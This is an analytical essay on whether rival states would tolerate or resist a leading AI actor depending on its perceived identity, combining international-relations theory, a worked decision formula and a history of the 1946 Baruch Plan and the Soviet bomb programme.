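# How rivals' view of the leading AI actor affects whether they accept it or act against it

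## The claim that rivals would accept some AI leaders and resist others

The leading actor in artificial intelligence (AI) is the state, company or international body that has the most capable AI systems and a real chance of staying ahead. A rival is a state that fears the leading actor could use this lead against it. How rivals would respond if one actor pulled far ahead is an open question in AI governance. A common answer is that it depends on who that actor is. On this view, rivals would tolerate a neutral body, meaning an organisation that no single state controls and that rivals believe no single state controls, but would resist the United States, China or a private company in the same position.

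The question has become practical because several American companies openly aim to build AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks (Patell and Guest, 2026, *Demonstrating Restraint*). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most such tasks, and superintelligence means AI far better than people at nearly all of them. A small lead in building such AI might grow. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how AI could take over more and more of the work of AI research, with each generation of systems helping to build the next. Researchers call the extreme version of this process an intelligence explosion.

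### The claim and its two parts

The claim is that rivals' response to an AI lead depends on who holds it, even when the capability and the cost of opposing it are the same. For example, their response to a lead that no rival could close for several years would depend on whether it was held by the United States, China, a company or a body that many states run together. If the claim is wrong, rivals respond only to power and cost, and would treat an international laboratory much as they would treat the Pentagon.

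The claim combines two predictions, that rivals would tolerate a neutral body and that they would resist a national or corporate leader. Either could be wrong while the other is right. If most of a supposedly neutral body's staff, money and data centres came from one country, rivals might oppose it as they would oppose that country. An international project would then do nothing to reduce their resistance. Alternatively, rivals might accept an American or Chinese leader, willingly or reluctantly. They would still tolerate a neutral body in that case, but it would not be needed to avoid resistance.

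The effect of a leader's identity is hard to isolate because real leaders never differ in identity alone. A state that joined an international project would probably get votes, inspectors and a share of the technology, and its calmer response might have more to do with those gains than with who was in charge. A joint project might also frighten people less because it moved more slowly than a national one. The same leader also looks different to different observers, as an American one does to London and Beijing.

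### What a large lead could mean for other states

Patell and Guest describe the main fears, which are that a state with sole possession of very powerful AI might design new weapons, carry out devastating cyberattacks or run unusually effective influence campaigns abroad. Rendall and colleagues add that some nuclear strategists think advanced AI could find and destroy an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that nothing gets through. Either would threaten the enemy's ability to retaliate, on which nuclear deterrence depends.

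In its strongest form, the fear is that the leader will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on all others and keep doing so. Researchers dispute whether this is possible. Patell and Guest explain that the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from a retaliatory attack below a disastrous level, which would require meeting many demanding technical conditions. Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's argument that rivals could thwart a disarming strike with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. They also report that other analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

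Governments may act before anyone settles the dispute. A rival's most extreme fear is that the leader would use its advantage to end the rival's existence as an independent state, which Patell and Guest call "trampling". They write that an adversary of the United States might doubt that a decisive advantage is technically possible, that the United States is on track to get one, or that it would want to use one to trample them. Only the last doubt directly concerns who the leader is. The leader's identity probably matters most to governments that are unsure whether a decisive advantage is coming. A government convinced that no such advantage can exist has less to fear from anybody's lead, and one certain that it is months away may not trust anyone with it.

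### The range of responses

Rivals have many options between welcoming a leader and going to war with it. The table lists them roughly in order, from the least demanding to the most dangerous.

| Response | What the rival does | Main cost to the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Lives with the lead because it seems tolerable | Exposure, if it has misjudged the leader |
| Acquiescence | Lives with the lead because resistance costs too much | Lost influence, with the fear still there |
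| Hedging | Cooperates, but keeps its own models, suppliers and partners in reserve | Duplicate spending |
| Refusal to join governance arrangements | Stays out of the leader's treaties, inspections and standards | No say in the rules and no share of the benefits |
| Counter-racing | Speeds up its own AI programme because another actor is ahead | Money, and less care over safety |
| Economic denial | Withholds minerals, components or access to its market | Lost trade, and retaliation |
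| Covert sabotage | Secretly damages the leader's models, data centres or supply chain | Discovery and escalation |
| Open attack | Strikes the programme with military force | War, possibly nuclear |

The order follows the risk of war more closely than the financial cost, since a crash AI programme can easily cost more than a cyberattack. A government can also do several of these at once, for instance by joining safety talks while speeding up its own research.

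Acceptance and acquiescence look the same from outside, because in both cases the rival complies or at least does nothing. The difference shows when resistance gets easier, for example because the rival has learned to make its own advanced chips. A rival that had merely acquiesced then starts to push back, while one that had accepted the leader does not. Any test of the claim has to account for this, because a rival facing overwhelming power may stay quiet whether or not it finds the leader tolerable.

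Some strategists propose that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening covert sabotage, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

An open attack can be preventive or pre-emptive. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, as when Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 to keep Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons. A pre-emptive attack responds to an attack thought to be imminent. The usual example is Israel's strike on Egyptian air bases in June 1967, when Egyptian troops had massed in Sinai, although historians still argue about how close Egypt was to attacking. An attack on an AI programme would nearly always be preventive, because training a model is not preparation for a particular assault. The motive would be a commitment problem, meaning that the leader cannot make a believable promise now about how it will use greater power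 later.

Rendall and colleagues give reasons for and against expecting states to attack a rival over AI. States that feared a rival's decisive rise have started preventive wars, and the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would become especially likely if a rival could see that the leader's systems were undergoing an intelligence explosion. But they expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they doubt that cyberattacks would reliably stop a programme. They also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over seemingly harmless research.

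The science-fiction point has weakened a little. VOA, the American state broadcaster, reported that Washington and Beijing agreed after their summit in late September 2026 to set up a channel for communicating about dangerous AI incidents. The other considerations still stand, and almost all of them concern power and what an attacker stands to lose. They would apply about as well to an American attack on a Chinese AI leader as to the reverse. Someone who thinks the leader's identity matters has to show that it changes a government's place in the table even when power and potential losses stay the same.

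### What makes up a leader's perceived identity

Perceived identity is what a rival believes about who the leader is, whom it serves, who governs it and how it will behave later. It has at least five components, and some can give a rival reason to accept the leader while others give it reason to resist.

The leader's regime type is the most obvious factor in whether rivals accept it. A rival may ask whether courts, elections or a free press can restrain the people who hold the lead, or whether the leader's political system is hostile to its own. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that the United States should stay ahead partly because superintelligence in the wrong hands could make totalitarian rule permanent. Rendall and colleagues reply that an American monopoly could also empower dictators inside America. A rival that takes this seriously cannot assume that today's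 constitution will continue to restrain the leader.

Past conflict matters because governments interpret new capabilities in light of the wars, occupations and sanctions they remember. Alliances matter because the leader's allies can expect protection, while outsiders expect pressure. But alliances also make the claim hard to test, because a leader with many allies has more chips, bases and money behind it, and a rival may be reacting to those resources.

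A rival's reaction also depends on who it believes controls the project, such as a ministry, a company's board or a council of member states, and that belief may not match the legal position. After DeepMind, a company that Google's parent owns, built the Go-playing system AlphaGo, Chinese military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power, according to a 2025 study by Xiao that Patell and Guest quote. Some of those who worry about a company leading in AI may therefore be worrying that its country is leading.

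The other components mostly help rivals predict the leading actor's future behaviour, which is the hardest component to judge. Patell and Guest describe the type shift problem: officials leave office, those who stay change their aims, and adversaries may suspect that a government's preferences will grow more aggressive as dominance comes within reach. Nobody in any government has held that much power, so good conduct under ordinary conditions is weak evidence of how a government would use it. The same doubt would apply to an international body, whose member states and senior staff also change.

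### Who leads in late 2026

American companies were ahead at the end of November 2026, but which one led depended on the measure. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174 on an index that the research group Epoch AI builds from many tests. The previous record was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. By 26 November, Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a personal newsletter and a weaker source, gave Anthropic and OpenAI the same model score, 174. Google led on Arena, a site where people vote blind on which model's answer they prefer. Its Gemini 4 Carbon had 1527 points in the ranking for 23 to 29 November, published by the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家, *AI 大模型周榜*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 was eighth, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, was 22nd with 1488.

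Most estimates put China roughly half a year behind the United States in AI. In data that run to December 2025, Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. More recently, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* put the gap at six and a half months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* started from six to seven months but suggested adding about two more, because American companies often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that Chinese models may end up as much as nine months behind.

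The state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3 per cent in October, the lowest on record. This need not contradict the estimates in months, because percentage differences in scores make gaps look small. On the Arena ranking, Kimi K3 is also less than 3 per cent below the leader in points, yet 20 other models rank between them.

The gap is also uneven across tasks. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint British and American government evaluation that tested, among other things, whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 for the top American models. That difference may matter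 more to a rival worried about attack than any general index does.

The United States has a much larger lead in computing power. According to Bogaart and colleagues, about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times the computing power of the Chinese ones, which alone should produce a lead of some 13 months. The institute also estimates that Chinese companies make up about half of that lead by distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. China's position close behind therefore depends partly on having stronger models to learn from.

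China's contribution is also spread over many companies. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American developers with a changing group of dozens of Chinese ones, so even if China took the lead, one organisation might not hold it for long.

Rivals do not have a clear AI leader to respond to. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said after the September summit that the United States has an advantage but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, VOA reported. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, similarly said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that every month counted, according to 80,000 Hours. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not obviously talk or behave, at least in public, as though it were trying to reach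 superintelligence first.

No government has yet had to choose between accepting an AI leader and opposing one, so the evidence on whether the leader's identity would change that choice is mostly indirect. It comes from the early nuclear age, surveys and war games, the alliances that formed after 1945, and international bodies that some states refused to trust.

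## Why a leader's identity might matter to a rival, with a worked example

Theorists of international relations disagree about whether a leader's identity should change how rivals respond to it. Some think states react to threats, which depend partly on what a powerful state seems to want. Others think nobody can know what a powerful state wants, so only its power matters. Separate work on bargaining explains why a rival might fight even a leader it knows is friendly.

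### The theory that states respond to threats

The older balance-of-power theory predicts that states ally against the strongest state. Walt (1988), in *Testing theories of alliance formation*, argued that they ally against the most threatening one, a view called balance-of-threat theory. A state is more threatening if it is powerful, is close, has forces that are good at attacking and seems to have aggressive intentions. Neighbours may therefore unite against a weaker state that seems aggressive, while offering little resistance to a distant great power that seems content.

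The two world wars fit this theory better than the older one. In the First World War, Britain, France and Russia had 27.9 per cent of the world's industrial production, against 19.2 per cent for Germany and Austria-Hungary. The United States then joined the stronger side. In the Second World War, American, British and Soviet defence spending was about four and a half times Germany's. Walt argues that Germany's aggression made it more dangerous than countries with greater resources. Iran, one of the four countries whose alliances he studied, made a similar choice in 1946. It sought help from the United States, then the world's strongest country, against the Soviet Union, which bordered Iran and had kept troops there after the Americans and British left.

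Walt adds that if two states are equally powerful but one seems more aggressive, others are more likely to ally against that one. This supports the claim that an AI leader's identity might matter to its rivals.

However, his cases do not isolate the effect of intentions. The Soviet Union was close to Iran, strong and pushy, so we cannot tell from Iran's choice how much each of these mattered. Germany and the Soviet Union had already shown how they would behave, whereas rivals may have to judge an AI leader before it has used its advantage.

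### The argument that nobody can know a leader's intentions

Structural realists explain world politics by the distribution of power among states. *Addressing the China Challenge*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, compares states in this theory to billiard balls, which may differ in colour but react in the same way. John Mearsheimer, a leading structural realist, said in the interview *Conversations in International Relations* that this view depends on the assumption that states can never be certain of one another's intentions, which leads them to compete for security. He also thinks that China's leaders would seek power even if China were a democracy.

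Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, defends this assumption in detail. He argues that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour reliably reveals its intentions, by which he means its plans to threaten or use force. His policy brief, International Security's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, goes through the evidence that a rival might rely on:

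- **Democracy.** Leaders can use their access to secret information and their authority over security to get round a peaceful public. Only a handful of people know the real plans, even in an open society.
- **Shared ideology.** Germany fought four other liberal great powers in the First World War.
- **Arms cuts.** Great powers rarely make large ones, because cuts could leave them vulnerable and make them look irresolute.
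- **International institutions.** Powerful states cannot be forced to obey the rules they establish, and they have often broken promises about the use of force.
- **Past conduct.** It is a good guide only if the leader, the goals and the circumstances all stay the same, which they seldom do.

Even if a rival could discover a state's present intentions, the state's future leaders might change them. If Rosato is right, much of what people cite in favour of an American or international AI leader shouldn't reassure anyone.

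Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) contest his argument in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?*, a set of replies in the same journal. One difficulty with the argument is that a government can be unsure about two leaders and still find one more dangerous. It might put the chance that one would attack it at 5 per cent and the other at 50 per cent, without being confident about either. In his later book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, Rosato re-examines pairs of states that supposedly trusted each other, including Britain and the United States from 1895 to 1906, and finds that they were acutely uncertain about each other's intentions and competed for security. However, none of those pairs went to war with each other in the years he covers, so uncertainty may be enough to cause competition but not an attack.

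### Why a rival might fight a friendly leader

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, started from the puzzle that wars destroy things, so both sides should prefer some peaceful deal to fighting. The commitment problem is one reason they may fail to reach a deal, and it can lead to war even when each side knows the other's strength and motives perfectly.

Suppose two states are dividing a territory. Each would have an even chance of winning all of it in a war, but the war would destroy a fifth of its value. Each can then expect 40 per cent of the original value from fighting, which is half of the remaining 80 per cent. Both would do better with an even split.

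Now suppose both states know that one's chance of winning will soon rise to 80 per cent. After that, the rising state could expect 64 per cent from a war and would not settle for less. The declining state would be left with 36 per cent, which is less than the 40 it can expect by fighting now. The rising state would like to promise to keep the even split, but nobody could enforce the promise, and once it was stronger it would have reason to ask for more. It could hand over the whole territory until the shift, but that brief gain would not make up for a permanently smaller share if the declining state cares enough about the future. The declining state therefore attacks, although both would have preferred keeping the even split to fighting.

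Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the shift in power has to be both large and rapid to cause this problem. If the rising state's chance of winning increased only to 70 per cent, the declining state would be left with 44 per cent and would prefer peace. A rise spread over decades would also be less dangerous, since the rising state would have years to compensate the other. An ordinary lead in AI may not be large or fast enough, but an intelligence explosion might be.

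In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once the other is stronger, rather than an attack. His example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but controlling much more oil would have given it a great deal of bargaining power. Similarly, an AI leader with no wish to conquer anyone could still get its way on trade, disputed territory or access to technology, because others would have no good alternative to agreeing.

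The leader's friendliness today does not solve this problem, because its later demands would come from its strength, even if its intentions stayed the same. Fearon's other example is Russia before 1914. Austria-Hungary and Germany feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans, and Russia could not have credibly promised not to. He adds that this fear probably did not cause the war by itself, though it made Germany much more willing to risk one.

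Identity still matters, however. Fearon leaves out uncertainty about motives to isolate the commitment problem, but he says that such uncertainty surely matters in practice. Identity also affects how much the two sides disagree about, and a rising state can do little harm to a country with which it has few disputes. Learning who a leader is can also make war more likely. Powell describes how Britain became surer during 1939 that no concession it was willing to make would satisfy Hitler. Shortly before the war, Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, told the prime minister that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler.

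In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence. He thinks the danger comes from the leader's inability to guarantee how it will behave, not from the technology itself. If the leader could guarantee that it would share the benefits and not trample anyone, other countries would much prefer that to risking nuclear war. But a state with a decisive advantage could break any earlier promise without being punished.

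### A worked example

Combining these ideas in a simple formula helps to show when the leader's identity would matter. The rival attacks when

s × q × p × L > C

where

- s is the chance that the attack works;
- q is the chance that the leader would otherwise gain a decisive advantage;
- p is the rival's belief, as a probability, that the leader would use this advantage against it;
- L is what the rival would then lose;
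- C is the cost of attacking, in the same units as L.

If the rival does nothing, its expected loss is q × p × L. An attack removes that loss with probability s, so the left side of the formula is the loss the rival expects to avoid by attacking.

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates. Let s be 0.4, q 0.3, L 100 and C 4. The rival attacks if p is above 4 ÷ (0.4 × 0.3 × 100), or about 0.33. Suppose it puts the chance that a joint international body would use a decisive advantage against it at 10 per cent, and the chance that a hostile state would at 50 per cent. Attacking the joint body would reduce the rival's expected loss by 1.2, which is less than C, so it tolerates the body. Attacking the hostile state would reduce its expected loss by 6, which is more than C, so it attacks.

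The table changes one number at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Value of p above which the rival attacks | Response to joint body (p = 0.1) | Response to hostile state (p = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | Tolerates | Attacks |
| C rises to 20 | None, because p cannot exceed 1 | Tolerates | Tolerates |
| L rises to 1,000 | 0.033 | Attacks | Attacks |
| q falls to 0.1 | None, because p cannot exceed 1 | Tolerates | Tolerates |
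| q rises to 0.5 | 0.2 | Tolerates | Attacks |

The leader's identity affects the rival's decision only when the possible loss, L, is in a middle range. If attacking would hurt the rival too much compared with that loss, it tolerates any leader. If the loss is large enough, for example because the rival thinks its existence is at stake, it attacks even a leader it mostly trusts. With the starting values for s, q and C, the rival treats the two leaders differently only when L is between about 67 and 333. That range depends on how far apart the two values of p are. If the rival suspected that one country really ran the joint body and raised p for that body to 0.3, the range would shrink to between about 67 and 111.

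The sceptics of intentions are therefore right when L is very large, because even a small doubt about the leader is then enough to justify an attack, and Rosato is surely right that rivals will always have small doubts. But they are wrong when L is moderate, since the difference between a small doubt and a large one can then decide whether there is a war.

Estimates of q differ enough to change the result. Delaney thinks a country that alone built superintelligence would have a more than 50 per cent chance of gaining a decisive advantage. A reader who had researched the question replied that he would put the chance below 10 per cent. In the example, a rival that agreed with the reader would never attack. If it agreed with Delaney, it would attack any leader whose p was above 0.2, and possibly some with a lower p.

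The rival's decision depends on its own estimate, even if that estimate is wrong. Karl Mueller, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), points out that leaders might attack out of fear of a disarming strike even if such a strike were technically impossible. L would be smaller if the rival expected its loss to be temporary, and Patell and Guest note that adversaries might expect to catch up eventually.

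### How identity can change the cost of an attack

A leader's identity can affect C and s as well as p. If a rival attacks a joint project, all the project's members might retaliate. Suppose the rival trusts the joint project no more than it trusts the hostile state, so that p is 0.5 for both, but the members' combined retaliation would raise C from 4 to 8. An attack would still save the rival only 6, so it would leave the project alone. If the members had also spread the data centres over several countries, s might fall from 0.4 to 0.2, and an attack would save the rival only 3.

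A rival that held back for these reasons would have tolerated the project without accepting it. If the members quarreled, or if the rival found a way to sabotage the project secretly, C would drop and the rival might attack after all.

### What the formula leaves out

The biggest omission is what happens after an attack fails. C covers the immediate loss from attacking, but a failed attack may also make the leader more hostile and so worsen the rival's later position. With the starting values, the rival expects to lose 15 if it leaves the hostile state alone. If it attacks, it loses 4 and still faces the original danger 60 per cent of the time. If a failed attack leaves p at 0.5, the total expected loss is 13, so attacking is worthwhile. But if it raises p to 0.8, the total is 18.4 and the rival would do better to hold back.

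This effect can protect a trusted leader even when the stakes are very high. Under the simple formula, the rival attacks the joint body when L is 1,000. But if a failed attack would raise p from 0.1 to just 0.15, the rival would be better off leaving the body alone. For the same to be true of the hostile state, p would have to rise from 0.5 to more than 0.81. The difference arises because a rival has more goodwill to lose by attacking a leader that is fairly well disposed towards it.

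The formula also counts only the losses from a decisive advantage, although Fearon's declining state fears a series of worse bargains even if its rival never gains one. And it compares attacking with doing nothing, but the rival could also speed up its own programme, wait for better information or negotiate. Fearon points out that a rising state can reduce the incentive to attack it by giving away some of the sources of its new strength, as European powers sometimes did when they let others make compensating gains in territory. In the example, if the hostile state shared enough technology to cut the rival's possible loss from 100 to 60, an attack would spare the rival a loss of only 3.6 but cause it a loss of 4. The rival would then have no reason to attack, even though it trusted the hostile state no more than before.

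## The American atomic monopoly and the Baruch Plan, 1945 to 1949

Fearon noted that a rising state can make itself less frightening by giving away some of the sources of its new strength. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to do this by handing atomic technology to an international authority and eventually disposing of its own weapons. The Soviet Union refused, and tested its own bomb in 1949.

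The American lead was large but not a decisive strategic advantage. The United States had 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, according to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), which studies the period for lessons on governing AI and other new technologies. The Soviet army could probably have overrun much of Europe in response to an American attack.

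### From the Acheson-Lilienthal report to Baruch's plan

In December 1945 the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers proposed a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission to work out how to limit atomic energy to peaceful uses. To prepare an American position, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson appointed five consultants. David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power agency, chaired the group. Its best-known member was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb.

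In March 1946 the consultants finished *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would do the dangerous work itself. The Authority would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that could make bomb material, and eventually take over research on explosives. Countries could still do other research and run power stations under licence. Acheson's committee agreed that an agency with only police powers had little hope of restraining national programmes otherwise held back only by a promise.

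This arrangement was attractive because any national plant for making bomb material would itself break the rules, so inspectors would not have to prove what it was for. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would be left with far more plants than the others if the authority collapsed.

The transition to international control was harder. In a covering letter, Acheson's committee described at least four stages of disclosure, with the design of the bomb coming last. It thought that even the first stage might cut a year from the five that a well-equipped country would need to build its own bomb. It also stressed that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when the international authority began work, and that the American government would decide when to stop.

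President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier popular with Congress, to present the proposal, and Baruch changed it. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded swift punishment for violators, with no country able to veto it. Under this rule, the five permanent members of the Security Council could not have blocked UN sanctions in atomic matters. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the controls were working.

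Baruch also wanted the authority to gather complete information on uranium and thorium supplies early on. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a survey of Soviet resources and see a hidden American veto in it, because the United States could learn what the Soviet Union had and then abandon the process. The speech refers to the whole world's supplies, but the Soviet Union had more to lose from a survey, since the world already knew that the United States could build bombs and nobody outside the Soviet Union knew how close it was to building one.

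### Gromyko's proposal and the vote

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a draft treaty banning atomic weapons. Countries would destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six, according to a contemporary press report, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* (National Library of New Zealand). Because only the United States had any stocks, it would have to disarm, while the Soviet Union would only have to promise not to build atomic weapons.

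| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does dangerous work | The international authority, including all mining | The authority, with more mining and refining left to private industry | National governments, for peaceful purposes only |
| How others check | The authority's own operations, plus inspection | The same, with an early survey of uranium and thorium | A committee under the Security Council |
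| Punishment | Mainly early warning, leaving countries time to respond | Swift penalties, with no veto | National law, with the veto kept for any UN action |
| American bombs | Production ends at a stage Washington chooses | Washington gives them up once controls work | Washington destroys them within three months |

Critics said that Gromyko had left punishment to the violator's own courts. He denied this in July, according to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy*, saying that the Security Council could impose sanctions. But the Soviet Union could have vetoed them. He also said that the importance of inspection was greatly exaggerated.

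The veto probably mattered less than either side claimed. Several prominent Americans, including Acheson and the commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whatever the Security Council decided. But Baruch had made so much of the issue in public that he had little room to compromise.

The Commission adopted its report, which included Baruch's proposals, on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in *1946: Creating the Postwar World*, reported that Gromyko again objected to losing the veto. Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council, but the Council never adopted the plan, because the Soviet Union could block it there. OSTI's *international control*, a history page from the US Department of Energy, calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947.

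### The Soviet case against the plan

Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, told the UN General Assembly in October 1946 that the Baruch Plan was a device for keeping the American monopoly. *Pravda*, the Communist Party's newspaper, had asked why the United States could keep making bombs through most of the transition to international control. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, wrote that any controlling organisation would probably be American in reality. The United States and its allies dominated the UN, and the ten votes for Baruch's proposals were consistent with his view.

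Moscow therefore judged the authority by who would control it, much as the idea of perceived identity predicts. Baruch had proposed recruiting the authority's staff internationally, but this could not reassure the Soviet government because it expected to lose every vote.

Some objections to the plan would have applied whoever sponsored it. Wallace told Truman in July 1946 that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium. Washington was asking the Soviets to disclose both before it decided whether to continue with the plan, and even a government that did not want a bomb could have objected to that.

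Inspection itself also endangered the Soviet Union. In the late 1940s, American military planners had great difficulty choosing targets because they knew so little about where Soviet atomic facilities were. Inspectors would have located these facilities, raising s, the chance in the earlier formula that an attack works, while the United States still had its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any scheme could have given the Americans enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

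### The evidence that Stalin would have built a bomb anyway

Stalin launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, according to the historian David Holloway. His paper for the Wilson Center, *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, examines cables between Stalin and Molotov from Stalin's files. Holloway also reports that, about 40 years after the negotiations, Gromyko was sure Stalin would never have abandoned the Soviet bomb and said Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his weapons either.

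The cables contain one apparent concession. In November 1946 Molotov suggested calling for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed. This was more than Gromyko had offered in June. But Molotov was responding to American criticism that the Soviet proposals omitted control, and the inspection bodies would have been part of the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Skobel'tsyn had warned in October that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. Holloway thinks the careful drafting does not show that Stalin and Molotov considered an agreement possible or even desirable. In his view, Stalin wanted to deny the United States any political gains from its monopoly, and so needed an alternative that looked reasonable.

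This evidence is strong but incomplete. The early start of the programme shows that Stalin would not wait for an offer, but not that every offer would have failed to stop him. Gromyko made his remark from memory in old age, and Stalin seldom explained himself. Zaidi and Dafoe reach the same conclusion as Holloway, but they are hardly an independent check because they rely on him and a few other historians for the Soviet side. They add that Stalin did not seem to fear the bomb's destructiveness or an arms race, and that he opposed having foreign missions in the country. If so, the plan's main benefit would have meant little to him, and he would have strongly objected to its inspections.

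Gromyko was probably right about Truman too. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by the middle of 1946 the American administration had given up any hope it had of international control and was negotiating for propaganda. Many officials thought the bomb was needed to defend Europe while American forces were going home. Baruch and his advisers supported international control only if it required no substantial compromise from the United States.

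### Counter-racing and espionage

The Soviet Union responded to the American lead mainly by racing to catch up. Stalin decided to copy the American bomb. Spies made this easier, including Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had come to the Manhattan Project with the British team. The Soviet secret police also had 30,000 copies printed of a translation of the Smyth Report, the official American account of how the bomb was made. Soviet readers noticed that the report's second edition left out a problem with the reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, that the first had mentioned, and this may have helped them.

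One historian whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite estimates that the Soviet bomb project cost more in absolute terms than the American one. The first Soviet test, in August 1949, surprised most American intelligence officers and military planners. One American war plan had assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior science officials, had come much closer to the actual date in 1944, when they warned that other countries could catch up within four years.

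The Soviet Union did not attack the American atomic programme, but this is weak evidence that it found American leadership tolerable, because it could hardly have attacked the plants in Tennessee and Washington state. It had no atomic bombs, and it first showed the kind of heavy bomber it would have needed in 1947, when it displayed three copies of the American B-29.

Britain was America's closest ally, and its scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project. It voted for Baruch's proposals in the Commission, but it also restarted its own bomb project after Hiroshima and tested a bomb in 1952. So a government could want its own bomb without regarding the United States as an enemy, and the Soviet decision to race does not by itself show that the Soviet Union raced because the leader was the United States.

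### American talk of preventive war

The more realistic danger was that the United States, as the leader, would attack the Soviet programme to prevent its rival from catching up. Zaidi and Dafoe list several advocates of such an attack, including Generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot called for an ultimatum requiring Moscow to accept the Baruch Plan or have the United States drop atomic bombs on its atomic facilities. Imposing the plan this way would have made the supposedly neutral authority what Skobel'tsyn thought it was.

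Even Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher and pacifist, called for the United States to threaten war as part of a scheme for world peace. A member of one audience remembered him going further and recommending a nuclear attack before the Soviet Union got the bomb. By this account, Russell thought war would come sooner or later and would be far worse once both sides had atomic weapons, which is close to Fearon's reasoning.

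Zaidi and Dafoe give many reasons why Washington did not attack:

- The public was tired of war and wanted the troops home, and some policymakers thought that starting a war was against American principles.
- Officials were confident that the Soviet bomb was years away. Many even opposed a programme to detect Soviet tests.
- Many thought that diplomacy, alliances and the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Europe, could contain the Soviet Union.
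- The United States had few bombs, trouble assembling and delivering them, and poor information about targets.
- Even limited strikes would probably have led to a general war, in which the Soviet Union might have occupied Europe and parts of Asia for at least a year.

Most of these reasons concern the likely losses, the chance of success and how urgent the threat seemed. None of them is trust in Stalin, although Zaidi and Dafoe mention that some officials were less hostile to the Soviet Union than the advocates of war. Public support for preventive war grew appreciably only after 1950, when the Soviet Union already had the bomb. Hostility alone had not been enough to prompt an attack while one seemed unnecessary and likely to bring heavy losses.

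This account needs some caution because Zaidi and Dafoe draw it largely from other historians, especially a 1990 article by Russell Buhite and Christopher Hamel. They also mistakenly write that Truman briefly considered a preventive strike after the first Soviet hydrogen bomb test in 1953. Truman left office in January of that year, and the test was in August. This mistake does not affect the reasons for restraint in the 1940s.

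### What the obstacle was

Stalin's wish for his own weapon was probably enough to defeat any plan, though a better-designed one might have made his refusal more embarrassing. Even if the United States had offered to destroy its bombs first, as Gromyko demanded, it would still have had the scientists, plants and experience to rebuild them faster than anyone else. Stalin would have had to remain permanently behind in knowledge or trust an international authority to close the gap.

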